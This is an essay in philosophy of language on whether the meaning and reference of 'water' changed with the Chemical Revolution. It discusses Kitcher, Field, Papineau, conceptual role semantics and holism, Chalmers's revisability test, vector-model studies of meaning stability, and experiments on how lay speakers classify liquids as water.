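The rules have some odd consequences. "Either ice is water or it isn't" was true in 1750, although neither "ice is water" nor "ice isn't water" was true. Sentences about identity are more awkward. "Water is the same thing as liquid H2O" is neither true nor false, and neither is "water is the same thing as H2O in any state". Together they imply that liquid H2O is the same thing as H2O in any state, which is false. Frost-Arnold and Beebe count the parallel result for Charley as a drawback, since we expect a valid argument with a false conclusion to have a false premise. The drawback seems acceptable, because no assignment makes both premises true, so the argument can't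 lead from truths to a falsehood.

A confused name is one that speakers use for two or more things they mistake for one. A study of how people judge sentences containing such names found that speakers without philosophical training treat them as referring to one or more things. This counts against theories on which a confused name refers to nothing, though a word for a substance may not behave like a name for an individual, such as an ant.

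### One word, several ways of fixing it

Philip Kitcher (1982) argues in *Genes* that a single word often refers to different things in different utterances, because speakers fix its reference in different ways.

On Kitcher's view, every use of a word goes back to an initiating event, in which someone is in causal contact with a thing or intends to refer to whatever fits a description. Later speakers can rely on such an event without having been there. A word's reference potential is the set of all events that can initiate its use for a speaker or a community. Kitcher thinks a word's connections to the world "are frequently renewed and extended", whereas Kripke and Putnam often wrote as if a word had a single baptism.

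Kitcher's best-known example is Priestley's "dephlogisticated air". If the phrase always meant air without phlogiston, it never referred to anything, because there is no phlogiston. But Priestley breathed the gas he had collected, which was oxygen, and reported that his chest felt light afterwards. It would be odd to say that this report was about nothing. Kitcher's solution is that the phrase failed to refer when Priestley used it for whatever fit the description, but referred to oxygen when he used it for the gas in his apparatus.

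To decide which is which, Kitcher asks what best explains why the speaker said what he did, assuming that his beliefs and desires are connected to the world in much the way ours are. He lists three things that a scientist usually intends:

- to refer to what others refer to
- to refer to natural kinds
- to refer to what he can specify

A speaker's intention to talk about a particular substance can conflict with his description of it. Priestley presumably wanted above all to talk about the stuff he had breathed when he described how it felt to breathe the gas, but his description mattered more when he explained what phlogiston does in combustion.

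A combination like this has advantages over simpler theories, which face the usual dilemma that Hao describes in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*. If only descriptions fix reference, scientists' words keep losing their referents as theories change, but if causal contact alone fixes it, hardly any word ever fails to refer. Kitcher can say that a word referred when it was used in the laboratory but failed to refer when it was used in the treatise.

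For "water", the reference potential changed roughly like this:

| Way of fixing the reference | 1750 | Lavoisier's followers, 1790 | Chemists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing to what is in the well | yes | yes | yes |
| Relying on other people's use | yes | yes | yes |
| "The cold and wet element" | some scholars | no | no |
| "What forms when hydrogen burns in oxygen" | no | yes | yes |
| "The substance whose molecules are H2O" | no | no | yes |

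Nearly everyone who says "water" relies on one of the first two rows. A cook asking for water from the well in 1750 and a cook asking for water from the tap today want the same stuff, though we now have many more ways to specify it. The exceptions are utterances that depended entirely on Aristotle's description of water as an element. Since nothing is an element in his sense, a few sentences in an old treatise may have referred to nothing, even if the sentences around them referred to ordinary water.

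Believing a description doesn't change what a word refers to unless someone uses that description to fix the reference. Kitcher points out that a whole community can use a word for things that have some property while agreeing that those things lack it. All of Oscar's neighbours could have denied that water was a compound, even though the water they were talking about was one.

The same distinction applies to opponents of the new chemistry. Some early geneticists denied that genes are parts of chromosomes. Kitcher says they still referred to parts of chromosomes when they spoke of genes, because those parts caused the effects they tracked in their breeding experiments. By the same reasoning, Priestley and Lavoisier both referred to the liquid on the table, though Priestley would never have identified it as a compound of hydrogen and oxygen.

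Adding a new way of fixing a word's reference carries a risk. When chemists began to use "water" for what forms when hydrogen burns, they assumed this was the same stuff as the water in rivers. If it had turned out to be something else, they would have had to drop one of the two ways of fixing the reference. Kitcher notes that a word can gain and lose so many initiating events over time that the latest set shares none with the earliest, even though each stage overlapped with the next. That didn't happen to "water", because people never stopped fixing its reference by pointing at water.

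### Narrowing as part of the job

Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science, adopted Field's idea in the late 1970s and argued that refinement is a normal part of how words refer. On his account, a word refers to a kind, roughly, if the kind influences how people use the word in a way that tends to make what they say with it more accurate over time. Reference therefore develops over years of investigation. If chemists find that they have been treating two things as one and start to separate them, Boyd would not conclude that their word had failed to refer until then, because correcting classifications is one of the purposes of words for kinds.

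David Papineau's less flattering explanation of how scientists settle such cases, in *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), begins with why loose definitions usually do no harm. Some assumptions clearly help to define a word, some clearly don't, and for others nothing settles whether they do. This is harmless as long as the assumptions that clearly help to define the word pick out exactly one thing, and that thing also fits the doubtful ones. Scientists need to tighten the definition only when a discovery shows that this condition fails. Relativity showed this for "mass", because two quantities turned out to fit.

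A word's reference can also be unsettled because nothing fits all the doubtful assumptions. People once thought that heat was a fluid, which they called caloric, and that electricity was a fluid too. Both theories were wrong for similar reasons, but we now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau doubts that any principle explains the difference. He suspects that scientists keep a tradition's words when they want to be seen as continuing it, and say the old thing never existed when they want to break with it.

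"Water is an element" might have been a doubtful assumption of this kind. If so, Lavoisier's followers could have declared that there was no such thing as water, only oxide of hydrogen. They wanted a break with the past, since they introduced new names for much of chemistry. But most people who used the word "water" were not chemists and would have ignored them, so the politics of science Papineau describes probably had less influence on "water" than on "phlogiston".

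Ice is a better test case for deciding between Boyd and Papineau. Lavoisier's gun barrel experiment shows what water consists of only if steam is the same substance as water, so chemists had a good reason to classify the two together, as Boyd would expect. But they had much less reason to call that substance "water", because they could have invented a new word for it and kept "water" for the liquid. On that narrower point, Papineau is probably right.

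### Choosing the candidates afterwards

Given a list of candidate referents for a word, Field's rules determine whether a sentence is true, false or neither, but they don't determine which candidates belong on the list. If we add "whatever liquid fills the lakes" to the candidates for what "water" referred to in 1750, "XYZ is water" changes from false to neither true nor false. Putnam would object that this candidate never belonged on the list.

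Kitcher's account of utterances has a similar problem, which Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, calls the retrospection problem. People who already know how the science turned out, rather than the scientists who used the word, choose which beliefs supposedly fixed its reference. We say that Priestley's laboratory reports were about oxygen because we believe in oxygen, but Priestley did not distinguish reports that depended on phlogiston from reports that didn't.

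It is hard to draw that line for him. If we use our own beliefs to draw it, we are no longer explaining what *he* meant. If we use bare causal contact, the qua problem returns, because what his flask held was at once a gas, an element and a substance that supports burning. We could also ask whether he would have kept his phrase for the gas or given it up if someone had persuaded him that phlogiston didn't exist. But even if that question has an answer, it is not obvious why the answer should settle what he actually referred to.

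Hindsight is not always a fault, though. Galileo recorded Neptune in his notebooks, taking it for a star, more than two centuries before astronomers identified it as a planet. He was seeing Neptune even though we needed later astronomy to know it. Field applied the same idea to present-day science in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Physicists expect a future theory of gravity to replace some of the quantities in Einstein's, such as the Ricci tensor, which describes one aspect of how space and time curve. Field thinks the term "Ricci tensor" is unlikely either to refer straightforwardly or to refer to nothing. If he is right, a word's reference can be unsettled before anyone can list the things it might refer to.

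People in 1750 could have distinguished some of the candidate referents of "water", but others can be distinguished only in hindsight. Anyone then could have pointed to a frozen pond and asked whether the ice was water. People knew that ice melts into water and that water boils away, so even without chemistry they could have understood the choice between a liquid and a stuff that takes several forms. If their answers varied, or they had no definite answer, that would be evidence from their own time that the word was unsettled. Nobody could have asked them about deuterium, so to say that "water" in 1750 partially denoted both H2O with the heavy isotope and H2O without it, we have to supply the distinction ourselves, as Field did for Newton's "mass".

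"Water" is also an easier case for Kitcher's account than "dephlogisticated air." Priestley's phrase has a mistaken theory built into it, so an interpreter has to decide for each use whether he was referring to whatever fitted that theory. The word "water" contains no theory, and very few people who used it in 1750 were trying to refer to whatever fitted a theory.

### How much continuity is left

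Philosophers cared about this partly because it bears on the pessimistic meta-induction. *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey, 1992) quotes Putnam's version of this argument, in which the terms of past science turned out not to refer, so we should expect the same of ours. If "mass" partially denoted something real, and some of Priestley's utterances referred to oxygen, then past terms referred more successfully than the argument claims.

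Someone can refer to a thing and be wrong about nearly everything that matters about it, so successful reference doesn't show that past scientists were mostly right. Bishop and Stich (1998) complain that philosophers, Kitcher among them, often draw conclusions about the world from claims about what a word refers to, without defending that step. Gouvêa and Brigandt, in *Conceptual Change*, add that the attempt to secure continuity through causal theories of reference grew out of a commitment to scientific realism (the view that science describes a real world more or less correctly) rather than the history of scientific concepts.

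Field and Kitcher can both reply that continuity of reference comes in degrees and has to be judged word by word. "Water" has a great deal of it. Its two candidate referents, liquid H2O and H2O in any state, coincide in every well, river and cup. They differ over ice and steam, but those had their own names, so almost everything people had said about water kept its truth value whatever chemists decided about them. "Mass" has less continuity, because its candidates differ in which of the central laws of Newton's theory they satisfy.

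Kuhn wanted to understand out-of-date scientific texts. He says that historians regularly find passages in them that make no sense, and that the standard response has been to ignore these passages or put them down to error. By Field's rules, the chemist of 1750 who called steam a different substance from water may have written something neither true nor false, and Kitcher could tell us what each of his words referred to. But a reader who knew all this would still not know why the chemist believed it or what else he expected to follow, because that depended on how his idea of water was connected to his ideas of heat, air and change.

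## Whether a concept can grow and remain the same concept

A chemist who thought that boiling turns water into air connected the concept of water to other concepts differently than we do. According to conceptual role semantics, such connections give a concept its content. This theory easily explains how "water" could mean something before chemistry and how its meaning could grow afterwards, but it doesn't explain as easily how the concept could grow without becoming a different one.

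### What a concept does

In a simplified example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, having the concept of a vixen means being ready to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. Most words have no such tidy definition, but the philosopher Ned Block points out in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997) that people can learn a word by learning to use it.

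A concept's role includes only some of its causes and effects. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), Block compares concepts to herring. Herring eat some things and flee from others, but their culinary role includes only what has to do with human dining. Similarly, the conceptual role of "water" includes only the causes and effects that matter for inference, decision and the like. If the word makes someone sneeze, the sneeze is not part of its role.

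Block's own version of the theory is narrow, meaning that the role includes only what happens inside the body. He imagines that his trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool and that he jumps in because he thinks water puts out fires. His twin on Twin Earth has the same thought about a pool of XYZ and jumps in too. The two men's words refer to different liquids, but the same explanation seems to cover both jumps, and Block takes what the men share to be one aspect of meaning.

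The philosopher Gilbert Harman, in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* (1987), defends a version that includes perception and action. On his view, part of what makes something the concept of red is its involvement in seeing red objects, and part of what makes something the concept of danger is its effect on what people do. The role of Oscar's concept of water would then include the rivers he sees and drinks from. His rivers contain H2O and his twin's contain XYZ, so their concepts would have different roles.

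Block thinks this version leads back to a theory of reference. Suppose an astronaut from Earth splashes down in XYZ and radios home that she is "surrounded by water". Her perceptions and actions now connect the word with XYZ, so her message should be true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, so he has to say that the role involves the substance she *normally* uses the word for. To explain how a layman's "elm" can refer to elms, he also has to include what experts know. Block replies that if we split Harman's roles at the skin, we get Block's narrow roles plus something that looks very much like an ordinary theory of reference, so their dispute would be only verbal.

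A two-factor theory keeps the parts separate. One factor is the narrow role and the other is reference, which a causal theory like Putnam's could explain. The factors can vary independently:

| Pair of expressions | Narrow role | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar's "water" and his twin's "water" | same | different |
| A pupil's "water" and "H2O" | different | same |
| Lavoisier's "water" in 1770 and in 1790 | partly different | same, if Putnam is right |

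On any of these versions, "water" had plenty of meaning in 1750. Oscar could infer from a night of rain that the barrel would be full, and he went to the well when he was thirsty. A chemist of the 1860s could do the same and also work out that nine pounds of water contain about eight pounds of oxygen, or that burning hydrogen would leave dew on a cold glass. He could also act on these new links, for instance by passing steam over hot iron to make hydrogen.

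### If every link counts

This looks like enrichment, since the concept gained new links and kept most of its old ones. But conceptual role semantics also seems to provide an argument that nobody ever enriches a concept:

1. A concept's role fixes its content.
2. Every inference that a thinker is prepared to make with a concept belongs to its role.
3. In 1790 Lavoisier was prepared to infer that whatever is water contains hydrogen, and in 1770 he was not.
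4. So the content of his concept of water changed.
5. A concept with a different content is a different concept.
6. So the concept of water he had in 1770 did not survive the discovery.

The second premise is holism, the view that all of a concept's links help to determine its content. If holism is true, Oscar would lose his concept of water whenever he gained a new belief about water, just as he would on learning its composition. Even hearing that the next village's well had run dry would be enough. His concepts of rain, soup and steam would change too, because they are linked to his concept of water.

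It even becomes hard to see how anyone could change his mind. Block (1998), in *Holism*, explains that if rejecting a sentence changes its inferential role, then a person who rejects it isn't rejecting what he used to accept. Kirwan, who defended phlogiston and then gave it up, would only have stopped using the words that expressed his old opinion, without abandoning the opinion itself.

Some holists accept this and say there is no real difference between changing one's beliefs and changing what one means. Their view is consistent, but it makes the question about "water" pointless, because learning that water is H2O would change the word's meaning only in the way that learning of a rise in the price of bottled water does.

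A two-factor theory can still explain how Lavoisier changed his mind about water. If his word for water kept its reference, he contradicted his earlier opinion when he called water a compound. But keeping the same reference isn't enough to show that he kept the same concept, since a person can have two concepts of Venus without knowing that they are concepts of one planet.

### Counting only some links

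The obvious reply is to reject the second premise by saying that a concept's content depends on only a few important links. If the link from "water" to "liquid" matters and the link to "element" doesn't, Lavoisier could stop believing that water is an element and still keep his concept of water. One would then need a principled way to decide which links matter.

One traditional way to decide which inferences a concept must keep to remain the same is to choose those that hold because of meaning alone. Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true only because of what its words mean, as "all bachelors are unmarried" seems to be, and synthetic if its truth also depends on the facts. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that this distinction is ill founded. He held that we test our beliefs against experience as a group. We can keep any one of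 them if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere, and none is immune to revision. Quine noted that some people had proposed giving up even a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics.

The case of water gives some support to Quine's doubt about analytic truths. In 1750, "water is a liquid" would have been a strong candidate for an analytic truth, but chemists came to use "water" in a broad sense that includes ice. Kuhn's example of two students of Newtonian physics who treat different laws as part of the meaning of "mass" raises a similar doubt.

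Block adds a practical difficulty with keeping only the inferences that look analytic, such as the one from "cat" to "animal". "Dog" has that link too, so the two words would have the same meaning. Likewise, "water" and "vinegar" are both linked to "liquid". To separate them, we have to add links to taste, thirst or rain, which look much more like ordinary knowledge than definitions.

Defenders of the reply could instead choose the inferences that explain the rest of a speaker's use of the word, without claiming that those inferences are true by definition. For Oscar, the basic regularity might be that he applies "water" to whatever is the same liquid as what is in the well. That would explain most of what he said about water, and the discovery did not change it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism*, philosophers have recently become more hopeful about drawing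 some distinction of this general kind. The suggestion fits Oscar well but chemists less well, because by 1870 the formula explained a good deal of how they used the word.

### Changing one's mind and changing the subject

In *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers tries to draw the line without choosing any links. He starts from H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson's 1956 reply to Quine. They granted that people might come to reject any sentence, but pointed out that people sometimes do so only because its words have changed meaning. If "bachelor" came to mean a sociable man, we would stop saying that all bachelors are unmarried, but this would not show that the old sentence had been open to doubt.

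Chalmers tells the two kinds of case apart by asking whether a person's later judgement was already implicit in how he was disposed to judge. In his example, Fred says that all bachelors are untidy, then meets a tidy unmarried man of 25 and says that a bachelor has to be over 30. If Fred would have said this beforehand about an imaginary man of 25, the judgement is "prefigured", and he has had an odd concept of a bachelor all along. If he would have counted such a man as a bachelor at that point, the judgement is "postfigured", and his concept has changed.

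Chalmers then restates the test in terms of credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Let *S* be a sentence and *E* all the evidence that a person acquires between two times. The usual rule for learning from evidence is:

- *cr*₂(*S*) = *cr*₁(*S* | *E*)

After he learns *E*, his credence in *S* should equal the credence he previously gave *S* on the supposition that *E* is true. If he is fully rational and breaks this rule, the content of *S* must have changed for him.

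Suppose that in 1780 a chemist gives "water is a compound" a credence of 0.05. He gives it 0.8 on the supposition that two gases burn to form their own weight of water and that steam makes hot iron heavier. He then sees both experiments, and his credence rises to 0.8. He has updated as his earlier conditional credence required, so there is no reason to think his concept has changed. If his credence on the same supposition had been only 0.05 and he still ended at 0.8, then either he reasoned badly or he came to mean something else by the sentence.

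"Ice is water" might be a different case. A chemist in 1750, told that ice and water have the same ingredients in the same proportions, might have answered that ice still isn't water. If so, and he later began to say that it is, the later judgement is postfigured. So the discovery of water's composition could have surprised everyone without changing the concept, while a modest change in how chemists talked about ice did change it.

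This seems a better result than holism gives, but the test is hard to apply to the history. We cannot ask a dead chemist what he would have said. The test also assumes, as Chalmers acknowledges, that the words describing the evidence keep their meaning, so we would have to describe the experiments to someone in 1750 without using "oxygen".

Another problem is that a person may have no credence at all in a hypothesis nobody has thought of. Block makes this point about Bayesian accounts of reasoning in general, which describe how people should weigh hypotheses but not how they come up with them. Before the 1770s, people would have struggled even to formulate the hypothesis that water consists of two airs. Chalmers can ask what an ideally rational version of Oscar would have thought, but the answer is then less clearly about Oscar's concept.

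Other philosophers dispute whether Chalmers has answered Quine. *Quinean Updates* defends Quine against the criticisms. *Epistemological Semantics beyond Irrationality and Conceptual Change* (2014) agrees with Chalmers that Quine's arguments do no lasting damage, but denies that Chalmers has explained why. Even if the test works, it is strict about what counts as the same concept. On the simplest version, which Chalmers takes from Rudolf Carnap, judging a single possible case differently counts as a change of meaning. Deciding whether heavy water is water would then change the concept, unless the decision was already implicit in earlier use.

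### Close enough

Block would rather ask how similar two meanings are, on several dimensions, than whether they are the same. He compares this to treating belief as a matter of degree in the theory of rational decision, which gets rid of many puzzles that arise if people either believe a thing or don't.

A small example shows how this might work. Suppose the concept of water had only six links in 1750, and that the discovery removed one and added three:

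- 1750: rain, rivers, thirst, washing, steam, element
- 1790: rain, rivers, thirst, washing, steam, compound, hydrogen, oxygen

Five links appear on both lists, and nine appear on at least one, so the overlap is 5/9, or about 0.56. How large the change looks depends on how finely we list what people knew about water. If we start with sixty everyday links and make the same changes, the overlap is 59/63, or about 0.94. The measure also gives every link the same weight, though for Lavoisier the link to oxygen mattered far more than the one to washing.

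Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, the best-known critics of holism, object that comparisons like this one assume what they are supposed to explain. We counted "rain" as a link that both lists share. If "rain" stands for the same concept on both lists, then at least one concept stayed the same through the discovery, and similarity hasn't replaced identity. If it doesn't, because rain is water and the concept of water has changed, then the lists share nothing and the overlap is 0/14. We could say that the two concepts of rain are merely similar, but then we need a way to measure their similarity, which raises the same question again.

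Andrew Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, grants that holism has such problems in principle but thinks it can avoid them in practice. One way to avoid them is to match the items on the two lists by something other than their content. A two-factor theorist can match them by reference, since people in 1750 and 1790 both used "rain" for rain. This answers the objection, but it makes the similarity of roles depend on reference, the other half of the theory. Someone who wants to use only roles could try to match the two networks by their overall shape, as one can match two unlabelled maps of a city by their street patterns. That might work for a large, irregular network, but it would fail for one with six links.

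### Many small steps

Similarity also differs from identity. If *a* is the same thing as *b*, and *b* is the same thing as *c*, then *a* is the same thing as *c*. But *a* can be similar to *b*, and *b* to *c*, even if *a* and *c* have hardly anything in common.

Take a concept with six links that loses one old link and gains one new link at every stage. Each stage shares five links with the next, out of seven that appear in either, so the overlap between neighbours is always 5/7, or about 0.71. The overlap with the first stage keeps falling:

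| Stage | Links shared with the first stage | Links in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The steps in this series are all the same size, and each is smaller than the change in the water example. Yet after six steps, nothing of the first stage is left. Setting a threshold doesn't help, because if an overlap of 0.5 is enough for two stages to be the same concept, then the first stage is the same concept as stage 2, and stage 2 the same as stage 4, but the first stage is not the same as stage 4.

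So gradual change is not enough to keep a concept the same. One candidate for what else is needed is the way thinkers keep track of what they are thinking about. *Concepts as shared regulative ideals* distinguishes a person's understanding of a topic, which changes constantly, from the formal relations among her thoughts that determine whether they involve the same concept. She is implicitly aware of these relations. For example, Lavoisier took for granted, without needing evidence, that the water he had thought about as a young man was the stuff he later decomposed, whereas an astronomer needed evidence that the morning star was the evening star.

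This seems right about how people experience a discovery. But if a concept stays the same as long as nobody notices a break, it could lose every link it had and still be the same concept. That is hard to accept, especially across generations, when no single thinker lives through all the changes.

### Measuring the drift

How serious a problem holism poses depends partly on how much a network changes when something new enters it. Computational linguists can measure this for words in a text by representing each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on which other words occur near it. Words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, used such models to test the objection that any change in the network changes every meaning in it.

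They started with Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only 5,317 different ones. They counted how often words occur within ten places of each other and used the counts as vectors. Then they added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words, and counted again.

Stein uses "glass" twice, and Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café. Before Hemingway's text was added, the nearest words to "glass" were "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". Afterwards they were "saucer", "waiter" and "table", and none of the original nine nearest words remained on the list. "Know" occurs 1,405 times in Stein and three times in Hemingway, and its nine nearest words stayed the same and in the same order. Its similarity to "understand" rose by about 0.0005 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

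Grindrod and his co-authors conclude that there are two kinds of instability. In absolute terms, all the numbers listed for "know" changed, as expected from the holism objection. In differential terms, which concern how words stand to one another, almost nothing changed. They think only differential instability could interfere with communication. Similarly, a map is still usable if every point on it moves an inch to the left, because the points keep their positions relative to one another.

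A larger version of the test used Word2vec, a program that learns vectors by predicting missing words. One model learned from 372,194 Wikipedia articles, and another from the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which made the text about 15 per cent longer. The ten nearest neighbours of "can" were the same words in both models, though two swapped places. "Atomism", which went from 9 uses to 671, kept seven of its ten. Word2vec starts from random settings, so some of that difference might have appeared without any new text.

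These results show that a network can be holistic in principle and still keep most of its words nearly where they were. They also suggest that "water" was so stable partly because it had a great many everyday uses, and the chemists' new sentences about it were a tiny fraction of the total. A rare technical word like "phlogiston" didn't have enough other uses to keep its meaning stable in this way.

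The experiment is less complete as an answer to Fodor and Lepore. It compares lists of neighbours by spelling, so "understand" in one model counts as the same item as "understand" in the other. This supplies shared items that aren't meanings, but only for people who already use the same words, so it would not be enough to compare a French speaker's "eau" with an English speaker's "water". Grindrod and his co-authors also give no general threshold for how similar two meanings must be. They suggest that communication may succeed by degrees, as when someone says he likes peas and finds that the cook has bought marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like.

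*Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks* (Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb, March 2026) examines the language of the Chemical Revolution. It covers 2,337 papers that the Royal Society of London published between the 1750s and the 1800s and that contain terms relevant to the discovery of oxygen. For each decade, a program sorted the nouns and adjectives into six topics according to which words tended to occur together. The researchers treated the ten most typical words of a topic as its core and the top fifty as its periphery, then linked papers with similar mixtures of topics to form a network.

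In the 1780s one topic had "air" at its centre, with "acid" among its core words. By the 1800s "acid" was at the centre and "oxygen" had appeared at the edge, while "calx" and "phlogiston" had dropped out. This fits the history, since Lavoisier built his system around acids. The network had between 400 and 500 papers at both the start and the end, but the links between them rose from 30,037 to 62,639, making it much denser. The papers also went from five groups to three, with less distinct boundaries.

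The shift from "air" to "acid" appeared only when the researchers analysed each decade separately. When they included all the earlier papers in each decade's sample, the old labels mostly persisted. Both results are accurate. The separate samples show what chemists were writing at the time, while the cumulative samples show what they had written so far. A reader who had followed the journal since 1750 would have been somewhat familiar with both the old and new usage.

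The study can't show whether any concept survived. Topics are groups of words that occur together, so a topic can move from air to acid because chemists took up new experiments, even if everyone meant the same by "air" as before. The researchers also say that their approach holds a concept fixed and follows the words people use for it, so they assume from the start that the concept stays the same. And Lavoisier's own papers are missing from the study because he wrote in French.

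### What the concept is for

Measurements of this kind show how much a word's meaning has changed, but not whether the change was a good idea. *A critique of Chalmers and Jackson's account of concepts*, by the philosopher of biology Ingo Brigandt, argues that Chalmers's approach likewise fails to explain why changing a concept can be rational. His own explanation, in *The epistemic goal of a concept*, is that scientists use a concept for a purpose, which sets the standard for changing it.

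Brigandt counts an epistemic goal as a component of a scientific concept, along with its reference and inferential role. The goal is the kind of inference, explanation or discovery that scientists want the concept for. If the goal stays the same, a change in the inferential role is rational when the new role serves the goal better. The reference may shift as a result, and that can be rational too.

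His main case is the gene. Early in the twentieth century, geneticists used the concept to predict patterns of inheritance, which they could do without knowing what genes were made of. By the 1970s even the goal had changed, and molecular biologists were using the concept to explain how a stretch of DNA leads to a particular product in the cell. The concept's role had changed greatly, and so had its reference, because some classical genes are not molecular genes and vice versa.

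Since the goal changed too, Brigandt can't judge the whole transition by a single standard. He divides it into steps and judges each by the goal scientists had just before they took it, because a goal that nobody yet had can't justify a step. In the 1940s and 1950s, geneticists who still wanted to understand inheritance had good reason to add what they learned about the effects of individual genes to the gene concept. They then became more interested in those effects for their own sake, and this new interest justified the next step.

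Brigandt makes these claims only for certain central concepts of science, mostly in biology, but they extend fairly well to the chemists' "water". Chemists of the 1780s wanted to explain which substances form from which, and in what proportions. Treating water as a compound let them explain the gun barrel and the dew on the glass by the same reaction run in opposite directions. This gave them a reason to replace "element" with "compound" beyond a preference for Lavoisier's vocabulary. Oscar's purposes were drinking and washing, so the discovery gave him no reason to change anything.

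However, a shared purpose isn't enough to make two concepts the same. Chemists used both "phlogiston" and "oxygen" to explain burning, and nobody thinks these were one concept. Purposes can also change a little at a time, as happened with the concept of the gene, so the problem of many small steps arises for them too.

This doesn't trouble Brigandt, because he never offered the goal as a test of whether a concept stays the same. He thinks it matters little whether we say a concept changed or was replaced, as long as we can say exactly what changed and why. Historians seem to work this way. Gouvêa and Brigandt point out that scholars have learned a good deal about how particular concepts developed without agreeing on what makes something the same concept, and that they often borrow the language of biological species to describe it.

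Brigandt's attitude is especially reasonable when a concept divides. Population geneticists still use the classical gene concept alongside the molecular one. The broad and narrow senses of "water" likewise both developed from the word as used in 1750 by small, sensible steps. They can't both be identical to the earlier concept, since they would then be identical to each other, and choosing one as the real continuation would be fairly arbitrary. The choice makes no difference for the water in the well, and there it is natural to say that people kept their concept and learned something about its object. It does matter for ice, which is water in the chemist's broad sense but not in the narrow sense used by someone asking for a drink.

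## What ordinary speakers count as water

Putnam thought that Oscar, shown the chemistry, would agree that XYZ isn't water. Researchers have put similar questions to people alive today, nearly all of whom have heard that water is H2O. Their answers are therefore evidence about how people use the word now, and only indirectly about how people used it before Lavoisier.

The experiments bear on two claims. The first is that anything made of H2O is water, give or take impurities, and tea is a possible exception. The second is that all water is made of H2O, and XYZ is the possible exception.

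### How much H2O is in the tea

In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt published four experiments with 159 undergraduates as *Water is not H2O*, a title Weisberg later reused. She asked students to estimate the percentage of H2O in liquids that people call water and in similar liquids that they don't. If people call something water because they believe it is H2O, the estimates for the two groups should be clearly separate, but they overlapped. Students put tea at 91 per cent H2O and salt water at 83 per cent. Estimates were higher on average for the waters, but students also thought that most of the liquids they wouldn't call water were mainly H2O.

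Malt then asked how typical each kind of water was and how central it was to human life. Typicality was more closely related to centrality than to the estimates of how much H2O each kind contained. People seemed to think of water partly in terms of what it is for, as they do with tools.

In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in Italy and compared laypeople with professional chemists. They registered their predictions in advance. For the estimates, about 23 people from each group judged 47 kinds of water, and about as many judged 47 other liquids. The ranges in the table run from the liquid with the lowest estimate to the one with the highest.

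| Estimated H2O | Liquids called water | Range | Other liquids | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 69% | 46–82% | 51% | 26–82% |
| Chemists | 96% | 85–99.5% | 68% | 6–96% |

The chemists estimated the H2O content of the other liquids fairly accurately, and still put some of those liquids above some of the waters. So knowing what is in a drink doesn't make people name it by its H2O content. The laypeople's estimates are harder to interpret. Someone who thinks a typical kind of water is only two-thirds H2O may just misjudge how much is dissolved in it, in which case the estimate is little evidence of how he classifies liquids.

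Typicality doesn't depend on the laypeople's grasp of percentages in the same way, and estimated H2O predicted it even less well than in Malt's study. Among laypeople, importance to human life accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in how typical a water seemed, and estimated H2O accounted for about 0.1 per cent. Among chemists, importance accounted for 65 per cent, and adding estimated H2O raised this to 67 per cent.

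To collect examples, Mazzuca and colleagues had asked 15 other Italians to name things very similar to water that people don't call "water". Five named ice and three named steam, which fits the narrow sense of the word that covers only the liquid. But six named the sea and five named rain, so people may have been listing whatever has a name of its own. In the corresponding task, where 17 people had to name kinds of water, four named white spirit, a paint thinner whose Italian name, *acquaragia*, contains the word for water, *acqua*.

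### Tea from the tap

The linguist Noam Chomsky imagines that somebody dumps tea into a reservoir as a new kind of purifier. He says that what comes out of the tap is then water, even if a chemist couldn't distinguish it from a cup of tea made in the usual way. If he is right, two cups can have the same composition although one holds water and the other holds tea. The difference is where the liquid came from and what people want it for.

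*Many a slip between cup and lip*, a review in Times Higher Education, calls this a "linguistic illusion". It says Chomsky creates the illusion by defining water as H2O give or take certain impurities, a definition that also covers clouds, beer and wine. But that is more or less Putnam's own entry for the extension of "water". If the definition covers beer, the problem lies in Putnam's account, and Chomsky's example is one way of showing it.

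In *One Word, Many Concepts*, Pietroski (2023) builds a theory of meaning around examples like this. He thinks a word's meaning is an instruction to fetch a concept from a family of related ones, much as a cocktail recipe calls for gin without specifying the bottle. "Window" can fetch the concept of an opening in a wall or the concept of a pane that fills it. We can switch between the two in one sentence, as in "The window they cut in the wall was nicer than the one they installed." We can't switch this way between a river bank and a bank that employs tellers, because those are two words that happen to sound alike.

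Pietroski grants that "water" may not allow such switching. He also grants that the word has a sense that applies only to H2O, and that Putnam's story brings this sense to mind, but he sees no reason to think it is the only one. Another sense might apply to any liquid that quenches thirst in the right way, whatever it consists of. He agrees with Putnam that either meanings aren't in the head or they don't determine extensions. Putnam concluded that they aren't in the head, whereas Pietroski thinks they are in the head but don't determine extensions.

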